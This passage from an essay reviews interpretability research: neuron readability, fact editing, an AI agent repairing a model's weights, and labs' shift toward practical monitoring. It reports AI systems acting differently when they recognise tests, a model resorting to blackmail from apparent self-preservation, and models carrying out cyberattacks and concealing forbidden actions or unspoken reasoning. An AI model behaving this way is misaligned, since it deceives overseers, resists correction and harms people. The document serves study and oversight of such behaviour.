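*The limited upside of interpretability* argues that an advanced AI system interacting with its surroundings will plausibly be irreducible too. If so, the most efficient way to predict its behaviour would generally be to run it in the same environment, and detailed knowledge of its internal workings would not be a reliable substitute.

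But irreducibility hinders prediction more than explanation. The whole mechanism of rule 30 fits on one line and accounts for every cell. Some predictions are also easy. The pattern grows by one cell on each side in every row, so after a million rows it will be 2,000,001 cells wide. In 2004, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that such shortcuts exist for many rules of this kind. They grouped cells into blocks, discarded some detail and found simpler rules that correctly predicted how the blocks would change. This worked even for a system that can carry out any computation. Even *The limited upside of interpretability* accepts that coarse models have a realistic chance of predicting what an AI system will do in unfamiliar situations.

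Developers often need only coarse predictions, such as whether a model will behave worse when it no longer believes that someone is testing it. Running the model in advance may not answer this, because the model may recognise the run as a test.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that studying a model's parts in detail will ever produce explanations people can understand. They argue that years of effort have produced no insight into AI behaviour because researchers assume they can reduce a very complex system to mechanisms simple enough for people to follow. They would start from large-scale patterns instead. Their claim of no insight is too strong, since the work on addition and on CLIP's misreading of labels did explain particular behaviours, but their doubt about whole models is harder to answer. The month before their article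 appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been optimistic about achieving an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

The length of an explanation depends partly on whether each part has a simple description. Neurons are the obvious parts to describe, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Their leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons packs unrelated features into the same neurons.

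For example, two neurons can hold three features if each feature has its own direction, at 120° to the others:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's activation by the corresponding number, adds the results and ignores anything below zero. If only A is present, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so the network correctly detects A alone. If A and B are both present, each gives a reading of only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons hard to interpret, because the first neuron responds to all three features, even if they are unrelated. Researchers studying a network like this would first have to separate its features, usually with a second network such as a sparse autoencoder.

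Nick Cammarata helped to introduce this explanation but now thinks it was mostly wrong. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata attributed the confusing neurons to ordinary faults in the design of early networks and weak tools for studying them. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after the design was improved, with the same size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions stood for broader categories, such as cars in general, where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds of car. If lack of space led networks to combine unrelated features, the small versions should instead have had the most confusing neurons.

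In language models, Cammarata explains most of the remaining oddities by how neurons developed during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Without this history, its uses would look unrelated. A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each extreme is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

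*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, reported more detailed measurements in November. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the main MLP layers of another Qwen model on each pass, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Using only a neuron's description, a second model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. In another test, the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a substitute could repair.

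The last two results are the most impressive, because a vague description would be unlikely to produce them. The 95 per cent figure is easier to overrate, because a description can pass the published test and still be wrong about most of the passages it picks out. If a neuron is active in one passage out of 100, and the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time whether or not the neuron is active, then among 10,000 passages the judge will correctly pick out 95 and wrongly pick out 495.

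The jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent has also drawn criticism. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work solid and important but points out that the two figures are not directly comparable, because some of the difference comes from the models and tools. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage also depends on how much weight one gives weak activations and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Mowshowitz quotes a remark that people outside the field greeted the essay as a historic event while interpretability researchers called it fine. Even Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a much more hopeful response, grants that Cammarata may be wrong, or right about neurons but wrong about the implications.

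Two questions remain open. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on models with unpublished designs, though it seems reasonable to expect that some of them do. The other question is how much the unread remainder matters. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so 2 to 4 per cent of their poles would be 65,000 to 130,000. A small average rise in prediction error is also weak evidence about rare behaviour, which may matter most to a safety investigator. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

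A complete catalogue of neurons would list the parts without describing the mechanism. But if Cammarata and Tigges are largely right, researchers could trace circuits in the original model without needing a substitute network.

### Does finding the cause show how to change it?

The work in which Kevin Meng and colleagues moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome began with a method called causal tracing. Researchers add random noise to the model's input for "Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer answers "Paris". They then restore the original activation at a single place in the network and measure how far the probability of "Paris" recovers:

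effect = p(Paris, one activation restored) − p(Paris, noise only)

A large effect seems to show where the model stores the fact, and therefore which weights to edit.

In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether locating a fact by tracing helps to choose which layer to edit. The size of the tracing effect at a layer did not predict whether replacing the fact there would work well, and edits could succeed at layers where tracing had not located the fact. In one variant of the editing task, the tracing effect was somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer was a much better predictor.

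The number-plate chip suggests why. An engineer who wants the barrier to open for odd plates could add a second inverter just before the chip's output, even though the last digit arrives at the other end of the circuit. Hase's finding undermines the assumption that correctly locating information in a mechanism is enough to know where to edit it, but it doesn't show that the tracing was wrong.

Later research found that locating components can help when researchers identify what a component does within the mechanism, and not only that it affects the answer. In 2024, Phillip Guo and colleagues compared editing components chosen for their effect on the output with editing components that appeared to look up the fact. Editing the lookup components produced changes that held up better when the researchers rephrased the question or changed the format of the answer, and it made it harder to reteach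 the model the old fact.

In November 2026, MIT researchers let an AI system look for a fault and repair it. Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* reports that their study, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, came with full logs of the experiments. They gave GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that tended to repeat the same reasoning until it ran out of space. Astra could run code and study the model's answers to practice problems, but it did not retrain the model. It traced the repetition to a direction in the weights of layers 15 and 19 and changed 131,072 of about 800 million weights, or 0.016 per cent. *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the results:

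| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on MATH-500 (difficult mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| Correct on GSM8K (school word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| Score on IFEval (following instructions) | 21% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the length limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The model improved mostly because it finished more answers, not because it gained new mathematical knowledge. Before the edit, it completed about 7 per cent of its MATH-500 answers within the limit, so it could hardly have scored much more than 7.9 per cent. Afterwards, it completed about 67 per cent and scored 48 per cent. Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, rarely got stuck in this way. When the researchers tried to improve it, they found no significant gain in mathematics, and its mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from one local fault.

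The Qwen repair is good evidence that an internal cause can be found and used. It is weaker evidence that Astra understood the cause. The successful session took about 20 hours, according to Инк, a Russian business magazine, and Astra could test its ideas on mathematics problems during it, so it may have succeeded partly by trial and error. Another experiment is better evidence that Astra can read weights. From the weights alone, it recognised which video games, including Pong and Pac-Man, several small networks could play. Networks of that size are much simpler than a language model, but the result suggests that AI systems could take over some of the searching that people find too laborious. People would still need to be able to understand and check what those systems found.

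### Why two leading teams changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would give a readable description of any activation. In December 2025, the team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they were disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own. They had judged autoencoders mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations from few features, but could not tell what a given accuracy would let anyone do.

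Nanda and colleagues had expected probes built from autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but in practical tests they mostly did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models, though they remained useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. Other obstacles seemed likely to persist. Reconstruction errors showed no sign of disappearing, models could compensate when researchers disabled a component, and more and more behaviour depended on long exchanges, tools and the random choice of tokens. Nanda and colleagues do not rule out complete reverse-engineering, but they regard it as one of several approaches that might work.

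They now prefer to start with a practical problem and use the simplest method that works on it. Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour at all on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising them. Researchers took two contrasting prompts and used the difference between the activations they produced to define a direction for awareness of being tested. They then subtracted some of it while the model worked:

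v = h(test) − h(no test)
h_new = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. This simple vector did at least as well as the directions that sparse autoencoders had found. The researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

The experiment supports the coarse explanation that the model had behaved well partly because it took the situation for a test. But subtracting a vector can have side effects, which could account for some of the 8 per cent. Nanda and colleagues call this a core difficulty of such work. A useful check is to subtract random vectors of the same length and see whether bad behaviour rises as much.

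The team also recommends using probes as monitors that need little compute, and investigating particular incidents in detail, for example to find out whether a wish for self-preservation led a model to resort to blackmail. It doesn't promise that these methods will reveal everything a model is thinking. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, Wiblin reports that Nanda no longer sees a way to understand AI systems' thoughts deeply and reliably.

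Some researchers think the new approach gives up too much. One reader, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and would have achieved less if they had pursued only plans likely to prove useful within ten years. Another reader replied that most progress comes from modest steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that if researchers keep only the methods that beat simpler alternatives on a practical measure, they may discard methods that produce understanding. Nanda and colleagues partly answer this by making understanding itself the task. In one study, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers who had not been told the goal tried to find it. This tests whether a method can uncover a deliberately trained goal, but goals that arise in ordinary training may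 be harder to recognise.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to descriptions of model cognition at other levels of abstraction. Unlike DeepMind, Lindsey puts much of the emphasis on new demand for the team's work. Models had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Written reasoning had also become a less reliable guide to this. For instance, Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving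 problems without writing out its reasoning.

The team therefore uses internal methods to investigate the causes of unwanted behaviour and to watch for misalignment that a model doesn't express in words. Anthropic now uses methods that translate activations into text as the basis for monitors on models in use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that natural language autoencoders had already helped in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, by revealing cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let Goodfire's researchers analyse the internals of its models, mainly to monitor and debug training.

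Lindsey does not consider Anthropic's tools reliable enough yet to be the main line of defence. That caution makes sense, since natural language autoencoders sometimes produce false details. Barez and colleagues count false confidence in a partial or mistaken explanation among the risks of using interpretability for safety. A monitor's false alarms take up investigators' time, but they can be checked by other means. If the monitor misses a harmful plan that the model never writes down, investigators may not know there is anything to check.
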